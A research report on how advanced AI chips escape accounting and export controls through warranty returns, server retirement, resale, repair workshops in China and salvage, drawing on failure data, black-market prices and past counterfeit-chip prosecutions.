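No supplier publishes how many AI chips customers send back. The best-known failure figures come from 2024, when Meta reported on the training of its Llama 3 language model. The run used 16,384 H100s, and in 54 days Meta recorded 419 unexpected interruptions. Project TBD gives the shares due to the chips: 30.1% for faults in the GPU and 17.2% for faults in its HBM. Together that is about 198 interruptions, which gives a yearly rate of

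(198 ÷ 16,384) × (365 ÷ 54) ≈ 8%

*Chip Failures, GPU-Weighted* puts the failure rate in large data centers at about 9% a year. The same anonymous project published both documents, and the 9% may well be extrapolated from Meta's run, so the two figures should not count as independent confirmation.

An interruption also doesn't always lead to a return. Some faults disappear after a restart, and one bad chip can cause several interruptions before anyone replaces it. The run used fairly new chips under heavy load, and new hardware often fails more in its first months than later. For these reasons, the customer return rate could be well below 8%. It could be higher for newer designs, which put more silicon in each package and run hotter.

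More recent evidence describes the kinds of fault better than their frequency. In July 2025 Meta's engineers wrote that component failures, chiefly in on-chip memory, HBM and network switches, caused more than 66% of its training interruptions. They also found silent errors, in which a chip gives a wrong answer without warning, in about one device per 1,000. A chip with silent errors can pass an ordinary test at the repair line, so a supplier that receives a seemingly healthy chip can't conclude that the customer lied. For the AI chips that cloud companies design for themselves, *Chip Failures, GPU-Weighted* found no published failure rates.

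Uncertainty about the normal failure rate matters more than the rate itself to anyone counting warranty claims to detect missing chips. Suppose an operator has 100,000 chips and 8.5% of them fail each year. That gives 8,500 real failures, and chance alone would move the total by about 92 either way (the square root of 8,500). Adding 500 false claims would move it more than five times as far, and a statistician who knew the true rate would notice. But if outsiders know only that the rate is between 7% and 10%, they would expect 7,000 to 10,000 failures, so 9,000 claims would look ordinary.

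Nvidia's accounts offer another view, in dollars, through the reserve the company sets aside for expected warranty claims. Published figures for this reserve differ widely. *Chip Failures, GPU-Weighted* uses about $2.81 billion, from Nvidia's annual report for the year to January 2026, and rejects the $8.22 billion given by WarrantyWeek, a trade newsletter. Project TBD's earlier brief used the higher figure and dated it to January 2025.

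The higher figure, $8.22 billion, does not add up. A year-end reserve should roughly equal the opening reserve plus what the company set aside that year, minus the claims it paid. In the series that Project TBD took from WarrantyWeek, Nvidia starts the year with $2.59 billion, sets aside another $2.59 billion and pays $894 million in claims. That leaves about $4.3 billion, little more than half the higher figure. The figures for claims paid, which jump from $81 million the year before, come from the same series and deserve the same caution.

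Even a correct reserve is a poor measure of the number of chips. It covers future repairs as well as replacements, includes networking gear and whole systems as well as AI chips, and reflects what management expects to happen. The reserve more than doubled in the year to January 2026, but Nvidia was also selling far more. Its data-center revenue was 92% higher in the quarter to April 2026 than a year before. In the same quarterly report, NVIDIA (2026) warned that the complexity of its new systems could raise warranty costs. The reserve does confirm that returns are large and growing. The interviewee's remark that Nvidia was struggling with hundreds of returns and that thousands would break its process is harder to reconcile with failure rates near 8%, unless he saw only a small part of the business or most faults never lead to a return.

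### False claims, counterfeit returns and empty boards

People have defrauded replacement programs for other electronics on a large scale. Cisco, which makes networking equipment, has long offered service contracts under which it ships a replacement before receiving the faulty part. In 2007 US prosecutors charged a Massachusetts man with abusing this service at least 700 times, using false names and private mailboxes in at least 39 states. The scheme depended on Cisco's willingness to ship valuable parts to strangers who made a plausible request.

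That would be much harder with AI chips. Nvidia ties each entitlement to a registered company, and its engineers can ask for diagnostic data that a person without the machine would struggle to provide. DGX buyers are also fewer and better known than Cisco's customers. A false claim for an AI chip would more likely come from a real customer, or one of its employees, with a real server and entitlement.

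Suppliers can mistake counterfeit returns for genuine products and replace them, as two cases involving iPhones show. In 2024 a federal jury in Washington convicted two men who had submitted more than 5,000 fake iPhones with false serial numbers to Apple for repair between 2017 and 2019, hoping to get genuine ones back. Prosecutors put the intended loss at more than $3 million. In an earlier case in Oregon, prosecutors linked one student to 3,069 warranty claims. Apple rejected 1,576 of them and granted 1,493, at a cost of about $895,800. The phones supposedly would not switch on, which made them hard for staff to examine.

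So Apple turned down only about half of the claims, even though it had designed the phones and could inspect them. An AI module is much harder to fake than a dead phone, and at around $30,000 a chip, the supplier can afford to inspect returns more carefully. But it would have the same problem with a dead chip, which can't report its ECID. Unless the supplier has another way to identify the silicon, it has to rely on labels and appearance.

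The closest parallel is in graphics cards, where a fraudster can strip a real card instead of building a fake. Repair technicians have opened RTX 4090s, Nvidia gaming cards that can also run AI software, and found that someone had removed the processor and memory chips before the card was sold. With the cooler screwed back on, such a card looks complete from outside. Technicians have publicly shown only individual cases, often with an unclear history, and these don't show how common the practice is.

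A workshop could do the same to a data-center module by removing the heat sink or cold plate and lifting the whole package off the board. A warehouse that only scans the module's label or weighs the box would record a return even if the chip were somewhere else, and a count based on module serial numbers would include the chip as returned once the board arrived. To confirm that the chip came back, someone has to remove the cooling, check that a chip is there, and match it to the one that left the customer's server, using its ECID if the chip responds.

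Nvidia's repair line probably discovers empty boards, since a technician can't diagnose a processor that isn't there. But by then weeks may have passed, and the board may have gone through the customer, the integrator, a carrier and a warehouse, any of which could have removed the chip. Unless someone checked the module at each handover, the custody records can't show where the chip disappeared. None of the published fraud cases described here involves a data-center AI chip, so any estimate of how likely this is with one is an inference.

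### Replacement chips sent abroad

When the faulty chip is in a country where exports require a US license, sending a replacement is an export too. A US rule called License Exception RPL lets a supplier send replacement parts abroad without applying for a new license each time. It long predates the AI-chip controls and covers most kinds of controlled equipment.

The exception also covers advanced AI chips. *Restrictions on all License Exceptions*, in the government's online edition of federal regulations (eCFR), excludes these chips from most exceptions when they go to countries such as China. In July 2026, RPL was still one of the few that applied. The chips and HBM fall under code 3A090, and computers that contain them fall under 4A090.

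eCFR's *License Exception Servicing and replacement of parts and equipment (RPL)* sets the conditions. Each replacement part must take the place of one part in equipment that was lawfully exported, and it may not improve the equipment's performance. The old part must either be destroyed abroad or go back promptly to the supplier or to a foreign firm that the supplier effectively controls. An AI module seems to fit the rule's definition of a part, which includes circuit boards with components mounted on them. Suppliers may not use the exception to build up a store of spares abroad, though they may top up a store that the original authorization allowed.

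A separate paragraph covers replacing whole defective machines. The supplier may charge only for transport and labor, and must ensure that the old machine is destroyed or returned, either before the new one ships or promptly afterwards. Equipment that has worn out from normal use does not qualify. *How to Use License Exception RPL*, guidance from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the agency that runs US export controls, repeats both points.

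If everyone follows these conditions, the number of chips abroad stays the same. The conditions are stricter than the commercial terms and can conflict with them. Suppose a customer in a restricted country gets a replacement module, misses Nvidia's ten-day deadline and pays the invoice. That settles the matter commercially but not under the export rule, because the customer may now have two working modules where the original license allowed one. Similarly, the contract lets a customer abroad keep faulty chips it has paid to retain, but the old chips have to be destroyed if the replacements came under RPL.

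The rule doesn't specify who must witness the destruction or how many days "promptly" allows. It does require exporters to keep a certification that the replaced item was destroyed or returned, but only for certain security scanners and for military items in the 600 series, not for AI chips. General record-keeping duties still apply to AI chips, so a careful exporter will have some paperwork, but an inspector may find no certificate for a particular H100 because the rule doesn't require one.

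The government can also attach a condition to the original license that makes every replacement need its own license. It may have done so for some AI chips, but license terms are seldom public. The supplier must be able to show that the first export was legal, which rules out chips smuggled into China. Their owners can't send them back to Nvidia without explaining how they got them, so they use unofficial repair shops instead.

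## Where do retired and broken AI servers go?

Operators retire some AI servers because the warranty has expired or they break down too often, and many others because a newer server would earn more using the same space and power. Retirement therefore probably releases more working chips than any other channel, and much of the second-hand trade in these chips is legal.

### How long an AI server stays in use

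Investors argue about the useful life of AI chips because a company that spreads their cost over more years reports higher profits at first. Amazon cut the accounting life of some servers from six years to five in January 2025, citing the pace of AI development, while Meta lengthened its own to five and a half. Michael Burry, an investor known for predicting the 2008 housing collapse, thinks the industry assumes far too long a life. He estimated that large technology companies would understate depreciation by $176 billion between 2026 and 2028, as Ma reported in *What happens to old AI chips?* (2025).

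*AI Chip Lifespans*, a note from Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, argues that old chips find buyers, but probably not enough of them. Most businesses rent computing power instead of owning it, and anyone who buys a used H100 also needs power, cooling and skilled staff. The likely buyers are therefore mostly the same companies that are trying to sell. As evidence, the note cites the rental price of an H100, which fell from a peak of over $8 an hour to $2.10 in December 2025, when an A100 rented for $1.35.

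The note concludes that these rents barely cover running costs, which seems too pessimistic. At $2.10 a chip, a server with eight H100s earns $16.80 an hour when fully rented. If it draws 10 kilowatts and electricity costs 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, power costs $1 an hour. Space, staff, repairs and idle hours cost more than that, but probably less than the remaining $15.80.

The center's argument about scarce power is stronger. In late November 2026, a B300, from the Blackwell generation that followed the H100's, rented for $7.19 an hour in the United States. At that rate, a server with eight of them earns about $57.50 an hour. If it draws 14 kilowatts, it earns $4.10 per kilowatt-hour, compared with $1.68 for the H100 server. The comparison is rough because the two rents are nearly a year apart. Still, an operator that can't get more power could roughly double its income by replacing its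 H100s, while one with power to spare has good reason to keep them running.

The research firm Alpine Macro, whose views Ma also reports, thinks worries about old chips losing their value are overdone. Better software can make an A100 two to three times as fast as it was at launch, and answering users' questions seldom requires the newest hardware. Google still runs seven- and eight-year-old AI chips at full capacity. The firm also expects demand from China's black market to help old chips hold their value.

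Used prices support Burry's view, if the available figures are right. Standard Mobile Company's *The Rise of Refurbished GPUs* (2026) puts a used A100 at $2,800 to $4,500 in April 2026, against $10,000 to $15,000 new in 2023. That is between 19% and 45% of the original price after about three years. A chip depreciated evenly over six years would still have a book value of half its original price. The company deals in used hardware and doesn't show how it calculated its prices. It also says that large operators now replace AI servers in under three years, which is hard to reconcile with Google's practice, unless companies that design their own chips keep them much longer.

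### From the rack to the recycler

A retired server usually goes to an IT asset disposition (ITAD) firm. Before it leaves the data center, staff take it off the network and either wipe the drives or remove them for destruction. The firm scans the server's serial number on arrival, tests the machine, and works out whether it is worth more whole or as parts.

Selling a server whole is simplest when the buyer has a suitable rack. That is realistic for a server with eight H100s but less so for Nvidia's largest current systems, which fill a rack, need liquid cooling and weigh nearly two tons. Few second-hand buyers have a building ready for one. ITAD firms will probably strip more of these systems for parts, although there is little public evidence yet because the systems are too new for many to have been retired.

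Stripping a server makes its AI chips harder to track. The firm received one server with one serial number and now has eight modules, a set of memory boards, some network cards and an empty case. Unless it lists the modules separately, its records may show a dismantled server but not the AI chips. Shredding, the remaining option, recovers metal worth far less than a working chip. It makes commercial sense only for parts that nobody will buy, unless the owner pays for destruction.

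When a chip is resold, the count should transfer it from the seller to the buyer. But company accounts commonly record both sales and shredding as disposals, and if the buyer doesn't report to the same count, the chip is no longer counted, even though nobody has signed a false certificate of destruction.

Cloud companies' published figures don't show how many retired AI chips leave in working order. Microsoft, which sorts retired equipment at its own centers, reported that it reused or recycled 90.9% of its servers and components in 2024, but that total combines reused modules with modules that a smelter melted down.

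Cloud companies' rules on destruction mainly cover storage. Amazon, Google and Microsoft all publish how they erase or destroy drives that have held customers' data. The usual American standard, from the National Institute of Standards and Technology, also covers media that hold data, and lets the owner choose between erasing and destroying them. AI processors mostly fall outside such rules, and because their high-bandwidth memory (HBM) doesn't keep data without power, there is little security reason to shred them once the drives are destroyed. Some customers, such as defense agencies, may insist on it anyway. A company might also crush chips of its own design, because outsiders without the software have little use for them.

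### When a lawful resale becomes diversion

US export rules define a controlled chip by its type and performance, with no exception for used ones. An A100 from a retired server needs a license for China just as a new one does. The rules still apply after a chip leaves the US, so a buyer in a third country may need a license to ship it to another country.

A chip can therefore change hands lawfully several times before a sale breaks the rules. The best-documented example involves gaming cards. Gamers Nexus' *THE NVIDIA AI GPU BLACK MARKET* (2025), a video investigation later published as an article, describes a man who drives around the western United States buying used RTX 4090s, which the controls also cover. He pays $2,000 for each card, gets it to China and makes just under $300. The people who sell him their old cards do nothing illegal if they don't know where the cards are going, and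 the diversion begins when he ships them.

Traders have offered much larger machines in a similar way. In December 2026, a Chinese reseller was advertising B300 servers stored in Malaysia to buyers in Russia, according to *A Chinese reseller is pitching Nvidia B300 servers stored in Malaysia* (Amir, 2026). If those servers entered Malaysia legally, sending them to Russia would be the violation, and the original seller's records would show only a normal sale to Malaysia.

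New rules can also lead owners to sell servers long before they wear out. On November 16, 2026, the United States closed a gap that had let Chinese companies use advanced chips remotely in foreign data centers. Soon afterwards, thousands of B300s went up for sale, according to *US moves to ‘close off indirect access’ as Nvidia B300s hit resale* (Stan, 2026). GPU Mart attributed the surge to the rule, and a vendor in Shenzhen said he also sold to Russians and Iranians. These are traders' statements, and none of them shows how many servers were sold.

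US export rules can bind buyers as well as sellers, although Gamers Nexus understood them to bind only sellers. One general prohibition forbids buying, storing, using or servicing an item with knowledge that it was exported illegally. A workshop that repairs a smuggled H100 could therefore be breaking US rules. Chinese law permits the work, however, and American officials can do little to a company inside China beyond blacklisting it, which hurts only if the company wants to do business with American firms.

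### What old and new servers cost in China

Prices for banned servers in China rose steeply during 2026. At the end of April a B300 server cost about 7 million yuan, or $1 million, nearly double its earlier price. The Standard's *Prices of Nvidia's B300 server at US$1 million in China* attributes the increase to a crackdown on smuggling and strong demand. *倒卖B300*, in the business magazine Caijing (财经杂志), records quotes in Shenzhen through the autumn and puts the American factory price at about $550,000. Ferreira (2026), in *Export-banned Nvidia Blackwell B300 servers are openly for sale in China*, gives a top price in late November of five to six times the American one. The most recent quote, reportedly $3 million on the black market, comes from 方 (2026), in *美封殺AI算力 輝達伺服器傳中國黑市炒至300萬美元*.

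Old servers became more expensive too. Servers with A100s, a chip released in 2020, had tripled in price by June, as James reported in *China black market Nvidia prices rocket in wake of smuggling crackdown* (2026).

| Date in 2026 | Server | Price in China | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 30 | B300 | About $1 million | The Standard |
| June 24 | A100, about five years old | Up to $82,000 | James |
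| September | B300 | Over 15 million yuan (about $2.2 million) | 财经杂志 |
| October 10 | B300 | Over 17 million yuan (about $2.5 million) | 财经杂志 |
| November 26 | B300 | Up to $3.4 million | Ferreira |
| December 3 | B300 | $3 million | 方 |

These are mostly asking prices, and few of the people quoting them had anything to sell. 财经杂志 followed one middleman who flew to Shenzhen in August to look for B300s. He went to a hotel where he had heard an owner was staying, and found 40 or 50 other middlemen waiting in the lobby and on the street. After two months he had not closed any deals.

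Shortages of new servers seem to raise demand for old ones. 方 reports that resellers in Shenzhen said in early December that B300s had run out and that buyers who couldn't wait had to take H200s, H100s or even A100s. In the United States, B300 rents were falling at the same time because supply was ample.

If the $82,000 server holds the usual eight A100s, each accounts for about $10,000 of the price, two to four times what Standard Mobile Company charges for a used one. The server price also includes other parts, so the true gap is somewhat smaller. Older figures are inconsistent with these prices. TechSpot's *China sees surge in Nvidia AI chip repair businesses despite export bans* gave $20,000 to $30,000 for a single A100 on Chinese black-market sites in July 2025, yet James's account implies a whole server cost less than $30,000 later that year. Black-market prices for single chips are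 probably unreliable.

Other evidence confirms that old chips are worth diverting. According to Fortune (2026), US prosecutors say one group shipped 400 A100s to China between October 2024 and January 2025, when the model was more than four years old. *AI Chips Fact Sheet* (2026), from the Washington research nonprofit C4ADS, lists a contract in which a Chinese state institute bought just four A100s from a supplier that was not an authorized Nvidia distributor. Neither source establishes whether the chips were second-hand.

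New chips are still far more profitable to smuggle. At the December price, a smuggler could make about $300,000 on each B300, compared with perhaps $6,000 on an A100. Retired servers are attractive because a dishonest recycler can collect hundreds of chips without breaking into anything.

### The repair trade

*In China, repair demand for banned Nvidia AI chipsets booms*, a July 2025 Reuters report published by BNN Bloomberg, describes unofficial workshops that repair restricted chips. Two firms in Shenzhen said that about a dozen small companies were repairing advanced Nvidia chips. The two firms themselves repaired mostly H100s, but also A100s and others. One had fixed gaming cards for 15 years before it started on AI chips in late 2024. It was repairing up to 500 AI chips a month and had a test room with space for 256 servers. The other, which used to rent out GPUs, could repair up to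 200 a month.

The first firm charged 10,000 to 20,000 yuan per GPU ($1,400 to $2,800), and the second charged about 10% of the original selling price. Their work included testing software, repairing fans, finding and fixing faults in circuit boards and memory, and replacing broken parts. The mention of memory is puzzling because nobody is known to replace a single HBM stack outside a factory. The firms may have meant chips with ordinary memory, or faults they can work around without replacing anything.

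BNN Bloomberg also quotes industry sources as saying that an Nvidia GPU generally runs for two to five years before it needs repair, which would mean that between a fifth and a half of chips need repair each year. Together the two firms could repair 8,400 a year, so their customers would have roughly 17,000 to 42,000 chips. This estimate assumes that both firms work at full capacity, which they had an interest in suggesting, and it leaves out the other ten or so companies.

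Nvidia called using restricted products without its support "a nonstarter, both technically and economically." The repair firms' customers evidently think it is worth the money, but their willingness to pay doesn't show how reliable the repaired chips are.

Gamers Nexus visited a different workshop, in Zhengzhou, which repairs graphics cards and tests about 50 a day. One of its main jobs is moving processors from worn-out boards to new ones. Gamers Nexus watched the staff rebuild an RTX 4090 that had already been repaired six times. They moved the processor and memory to a new board, added more memory, and in about two hours had a working card with 48 gigabytes, twice the original amount. Nvidia has never sold a 48-gigabyte RTX 4090. The finished cards cost a little over 20,000 yuan, about $2,800, and the shop said its success rate was 99%. Some customers order 10 or 20 at a time to run language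 models.

Factories do similar work on a larger scale. 3DTested describes production lines in China that move processors and memory from newer RTX 5090 gaming cards onto boards made for servers. James reports that by June 2026 rising prices had led more buyers to convert gaming cards for AI work. A count limited to data-center chips would exclude all these converted cards, though a 48-gigabyte card is a poor substitute for an H100 in training a large model.

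Dead boards are another source of parts. According to TweakTown, high memory prices in 2026 gave scrappers a reason to strip working processors and memory from broken gaming cards and sell them separately. Salvage from AI chips is harder to document. An unnamed factory told Gamers Nexus that Nvidia's rejects sometimes stay in China, where someone saves the processor and memory and scraps the rest. The investigators took it as support that a professor they met had acquired a device with a defective link. The story is technically plausible, but one anonymous source and one faulty device can't show how often this happens.

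Moving processors between boards also makes inspection harder. Heise online's *Almost perfect forgery* describes an RTX 4090 board fitted with an older processor. An experienced repair technician did not immediately notice the swap. If someone did the same with an AI module, an inspector who lifted the cooler would find a chip underneath, though not the one that belonged there.

### Broken for one owner, repairable for another

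Even good technicians can't repair some faults. In Tom's Hardware's *Dead RTX 4090 gets cooked beyond salvation*, new memory and several patched connections failed to revive a card because the damage was buried inside the board. Its processor might still have worked on another board. 3DTested reports that on another 4090, a shorted power component had destroyed the processor itself.

AI modules probably follow the same pattern, except that a workshop has to move an AI package as a unit, whereas it can replace the separate memory chips on a gaming card.

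| Fault in an AI module | What a workshop could do |
|---|---|
| Fan, cooler or connector | Replace the part |
| Power component on the board | Replace it, if the fault has not damaged the chip |
| Damage inside the board | Move the whole package to another board |
| Failed HBM stack | Very little, unless the chip can run without that stack |
| Dead processor | Nothing, except save parts from the board |

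An owner may scrap a module with any of these faults. Nvidia's warranty normally lasts three years, after which the owner must pay for repairs. American workshops seldom attempt such repairs on graphics cards because labor costs too much. The first three faults are the ones to worry about, because a module that its owner has honestly written off as broken may be worth repairing elsewhere.

A simple formula gives the most that a buyer can afford to pay for a broken chip:

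highest price = p × V − C

Here p is the chance that the repair succeeds, V the price of a working chip and C the cost of the repair, which the buyer pays either way. Suppose p is 60%, the share of returned units that Nvidia can reportedly recover, and C is $2,100, the middle of the range in Shenzhen. At Standard Mobile Company's average price of $3,650 for a used A100, a broken one is worth

0.6 × 3,650 − 2,100 = $90

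At the Chinese price of about $10,250 in June 2026, it is worth

0.6 × 10,250 − 2,100 = $4,050

On these assumptions, a broken A100 in China is worth about as much as a working one elsewhere. The Chinese price is the top of the market and includes the rest of the server, but even at half that price the broken chip would be worth nearly $1,000. In late 2025, when A100 servers cost about a third as much, the same repair would have lost money. Whether a broken chip is waste can therefore change within months, and a rule that lets owners dispose of faulty chips freely because they are worthless may soon be out of date.

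The work of repair shops shows that restricted chips are in China but not how they got there, and repairers have no reason to ask. An A100 in a Shenzhen repair shop may have arrived legally, because Nvidia sold the model in China for about two years before the ban. An H100 almost certainly did not, because the United States banned it before its launch, but it could have come new through a front company, from a retired server or from scrap.

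## How did discarded chips come back as good parts in the past?

Since at least the 2000s, workshops in southern China have pulled chips off discarded circuit boards and sold them as new, and some of those chips have ended up in American weapons. The trade dealt in ordinary chips, not AI chips, but it has the fullest public record of any trade in salvaged chips.

### Seven kinds of counterfeit chip

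In electronics, the term "counterfeit" covers both copies and genuine chips sold under a false description, such as used chips sold as new. *Counterfeit Integrated Circuits* (Guin, Huang and colleagues, 2014) sorts counterfeits into seven classes. The last column of the table is an inference from the paper's definitions.

| Class | What the buyer gets | Genuine silicon that left through scrap or surplus? |
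|---|---|---|
| Recycled | A used chip taken off an old board and sold as new | Yes |
| Remarked | A chip with a false label, such as a later date or higher grade | Often, though some are new chips |
| Overproduced | An extra chip that a factory made outside its contract | No, because it never entered the count |
| Out of specification or defective | A chip that failed the maker's requirements | Yes, usually from factory scrap |
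| Cloned | An unauthorized copy of the design | No |
| Falsely documented | A chip with forged certificates or a false history | Sometimes |
| Tampered | A chip altered to fail or leak information | Sometimes |

Guin and colleagues attribute more than 80% of counterfeit incidents to recycled and remarked chips, so most known counterfeits were probably real chips with a false history. The true share may be lower, because these types are the easiest to catch. A recycled chip often has scratches or old solder on it, while an overproduced one is made on the same production line as the legitimate product and may look identical.

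### From scrap boards to a Navy helicopter

The standard account of the trade is the Senate Armed Services Committee's *Inquiry into Counterfeit Electronic Parts in the Department of Defense Supply Chain* (2012). Committee staff asked large defense contractors and testing companies what suspected counterfeits they had found in 2009 and 2010. The companies reported 1,800 cases covering about a million parts. The staff traced about 100 of these cases back through the supply chain. More than 70% led to China, and nearly all the others led to known resale points for Chinese parts. The staff chose which cases to trace, so the share leading to China could differ among the other 1,700.

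Carl Levin, chairman of the Senate Armed Services Committee, described the usual route in the committee's *Hearing to Receive Testimony on the Committee's Investigation into Counterfeit Electronic Parts* (2011). Electronic waste from the United States and elsewhere arrived in cities such as Shantou, where workers took the boards apart by hand and washed the chips, sometimes in a river. Workshops replaced the markings with ones showing a later date or a higher grade. The chips then went to Shenzhen and other cities, where dealers sold them from market stalls or online. Brokers resold them, often several times, until a supplier to the military bought them as new.

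One of the traced cases involved transistors in a night-vision system that Raytheon built for a Navy helicopter. The transistors started with a company in Shenzhen and went through a British distributor and a Californian one to Thomson Broadcast in Massachusetts. Thomson did not need them and sent them as "e-scrap", mixed into 72 pounds of surplus stock, to Technology Conservation Group, which was both a recycler and a distributor. Because the packaging looked original, Technology Conservation Group sold the transistors as new to a Raytheon subcontractor.

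Nothing in the testimony suggests that Thomson or the recycler lied. The recycler decided that somebody else would want the parts Thomson had rejected. If Thomson had been keeping a count, it would have honestly recorded the parts as written off, and they would still have ended up in a helicopter.

Other cases were discovered by accident. On a Boeing aircraft, a chip fell out of its socket and rattled around inside an ice detector. The detector's maker, BAE Systems, found that dozens of chips from the same lot were used parts that someone had made to look new. Boeing took more than a year and a half to tell the Navy. Such delays were common, and IndustryWeek's *Senate Report Reveals Extent of Chinese Counterfeit Parts in Defense Industry* (2012) summarizes the committee's finding that most of the 1,800 cases had apparently never been reported to the Department of Defense or the police. It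 also cites the committee's figure of about 84,000 suspect parts sold into the military supply chain by a Shenzhen company, the largest single supplier the committee described.

### The GAO's undercover purchases

The committee also asked the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which carries out investigations for Congress, to try buying parts itself. GAO's *DOD Supply Chain* (2012) describes how investigators set up a fictitious company with an invented owner, staff and website. They applied to join three online platforms that sell hard-to-find military parts. Two accepted them, and none of the three called their references.

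The investigators then made 16 purchases from sellers in China. Seven were for real but rare or obsolete parts, five were for real parts with a date code later than the last date of manufacture, and four were for part numbers that did not exist. An independent laboratory tested the twelve parts from the first two groups and judged all of them to be suspected counterfeits. For the last group, the sellers sent parts marked with the invented numbers.

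The GAO warns that its sample can't show how common counterfeits are. Only seven of the purchases could have turned out genuine, because the other nine orders specified impossible dates or invented numbers that no honest seller could have supplied. The investigators also looked for rare parts and bought from among the cheapest offers, which made fakes more likely.

The laboratory results are more useful. Both purchases of one voltage regulator passed X-ray and electron microscope examinations but failed on their appearance, the metal in their pins and the markings on the die inside. The laboratory also asked the manufacturer about some parts, and the manufacturer's records resolved what tests on several expensive machines had not, by showing that the date codes printed on the parts could not be real.

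### Two prosecutions, and a larger one

The first US federal prosecution for trafficking in counterfeit chips involved VisionTech Components, a small Florida company. Between 2006 and 2010, its owner and staff imported about 59,540 falsely marked chips from China and Hong Kong, in 35 shipments worth about $425,000. According to the Department of Justice's *Administrator of VisionTech Components, LLC Sentenced To 38 Months in Prison* (2011), the company took in about $15.8 million from counterfeits in three years, and its customers included the Navy. The administrator knew that buyers had complained of chips that were fake or didn't work. The owner died before trial.

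In a second case, Rogelio Vasquez, a dealer in California, bought chips that his Chinese suppliers had pulled off discarded boards and remarked. He told a testing laboratory in China to write two reports, one with the true results and a "sanitized version" that left out the inspections that would have exposed the chips as used. Some chips he sold in 2012 ended up in a classified Air Force weapon. Investigators seized 169,148 counterfeit chips, according to the Department of Justice's *O.C. Businessman Sentenced to 46 Months in Prison*.

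Counterfeiters have since done the same with whole machines, which resemble AI servers more than loose chips do. Companies run by a man named Aksoy sold old network devices, some of them discarded, that Chinese counterfeiters had altered to pass for newer and more expensive Cisco models. The companies earned over $100 million in revenue, according to the Department of Justice.

### New rules for buyers and laboratories

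Congress passed a defense law on counterfeit parts before the committee had finished its report. The law, signed on December 31, 2011, required contractors to buy parts from the original manufacturer or its authorized dealers where possible, and otherwise from suppliers they could trust. It also required them to report suspected counterfeits within 60 days and barred them from charging the government for most of the cost of replacing counterfeits.

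The Department of Defense wrote protections against counterfeit parts into its contracts. Since 2014, larger contractors have had to run a system for detecting counterfeits and report what they find. A 2016 rule sets the order in which contractors must look for a supplier, and a contractor that has to go outside the authorized sources takes on the risk itself. The National Law Review calls the result close to "strict liability", meaning a contractor pays for a bad part even if it was careful. DFARS's *Contract clauses* (2026), part of the department's purchasing rules, still required both the detection system and the sourcing order in May 2026, though contracts reserved for small businesses leave out the detection requirement.

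Inspection standards developed alongside the law. Most come from SAE International, a standards body for the aerospace and car industries. AS5553 covers how equipment makers should avoid and handle counterfeits, AS6081 does the same for independent distributors, and AS6171 sets out test methods. The Department of Defense adopted AS5553 in 2009, before the Senate inquiry began. The standards are still changing, and the University of Maryland's *2026 Counterfeit Parts and Materials Symposium at College Park* (2026) included a course on that year's updates to AS6171. Guin and colleagues point out that the standards are mainly good for detecting recycled and remarked chips already on the market, and that none of them covers every class of counterfeit.

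Tests also become less useful once counterfeiters learn about them. Tom Sharpe, whose company SMT tested the parts for the GAO, told the Senate that SMT had found several new techniques designed to defeat the inspections then in use. SMT earns money by supplying and checking parts, so it has an interest in stressing the danger, but a Raytheon executive told the committee much the same.

### Did the rules work?

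Contractors and agencies report suspected counterfeits to a shared database called the Government-Industry Data Exchange Program. It received just over 250 reports in fiscal 2011, about 125 in 2012, and around 50 or fewer in each of the next three years, according to Defense News (2016). Officials and contractors said they were finding fewer counterfeits, partly because they had become stricter about which independent distributors they used. This explanation is plausible because 88% of the suppliers named in the reports were independent distributors.

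Most of the fall, however, came before the first of the contract terms took effect in 2014. Contractors may have changed their habits as soon as the law passed, but an unusually high figure in 2011 also helps explain the fall. GAO's *Counterfeit Parts* (2016) found that the figure was high because Congress was paying attention and an amnesty let companies report parts without naming the supplier.

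The GAO also found that many suspected counterfeits were never reported to the database. The Defense Logistics Agency, which provides about 90% of the military's repair parts, filed only nine reports in five years. The GAO found 268 entries labeled as suspected counterfeits in another military database, but could confirm that only 10 of them had reached the shared one. ERAI, a private company that accepts anonymous reports from civilian and military suppliers, received over 4,000 reports in the same five years, more than seven times as many as the shared database.

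ERAI's newest figures suggest some improvement. Akhoundov's *2025 Annual Report* lists 748 reported parts in 2025, 29.1% fewer than the year before. Much of that drop comes from a single batch of 248 fake fan assemblies, which was among the 1,055 parts in Akhoundov's *2024 Annual Report*. Without that batch, the drop is about 7%. About 69% of the parts reported in 2025, or roughly 515, were suspected counterfeits, and the rest failed to meet their specification. Between 2011 and 2015, ERAI averaged over 800 suspected counterfeits a year. If the two figures are comparable, reports of suspected counterfeits have fallen by more than a third, even though the world now buys far more chips. But ERAI's figures include only what companies choose to report, and manufacturers seldom report anything.

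The rules probably made it harder to sell old chips to the American military as new. There is much less reason to think they reduced the number of chips coming back from scrap, which nobody measured and the rules were not designed to control.

### What is different about AI chips

The counterfeiters mainly had to deceive the buyer. They sanded off markings, printed false dates and doctored test reports because a customer who knew the truth would have refused the chip or paid much less. Most inspection methods detect traces of that deception. A black-market buyer of an H100 may know that it is used, or that its last owner wrote it off, and only need it to run. The seller then has no reason to alter the chip, so a laboratory would find no tampering, and the buyer has no reason to complain.

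Even the old trade had some willing buyers. Sharpe's interpreter in Shenzhen told him that local manufacturers knowingly bought counterfeits, which cost 70% less than new parts, even though up to 15% didn't work at all. At that price, a working chip costs

0.30 ÷ 0.85 ≈ 35%

of the price of a new one, before counting the trouble of finding the dead ones or the failures that come later. This is secondhand evidence from a single visit, but it describes a market much like the one for diverted AI chips.

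Rules for buyers are therefore of little use against diversion, because a company that can't legally buy AI chips is looking for the doubtful sellers that the American rules help honest contractors avoid. A rule against diversion has to bind the owner who retires a server and the recycler who collects it. Honest buyers of used AI hardware still need protection from fakes, but that is a separate problem.

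AI chips are worth far more than the chips recycled in the past, so a thief needs far fewer of them to make the same money. VisionTech's chips averaged about $7 each, so one H100 at $31,000 is worth more than 4,000 of them. VisionTech's 35 shipments were together worth about 14 H100s, fewer than two servers hold. Recycling ordinary chips took a whole district of people sorting, washing and printing, but one dishonest employee at a recycling firm could make as much money from a few trays of AI modules.

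The price of an AI chip makes careful checking affordable, as it does for warranty returns. The most reliable inspections take days or weeks per device, so laboratories apply them only to small samples (Thummala, Winton and colleagues, 2026, *Out-of-Band Power Side-Channel Detection for Semiconductor Supply Chain Integrity at Scale*). If an inspection cost $1,000 (an invented figure), nobody would do it for a $7 chip, but it would add only about 3% to the cost of an H100. An inspector could therefore reasonably examine every AI chip due for destruction instead of a sample.

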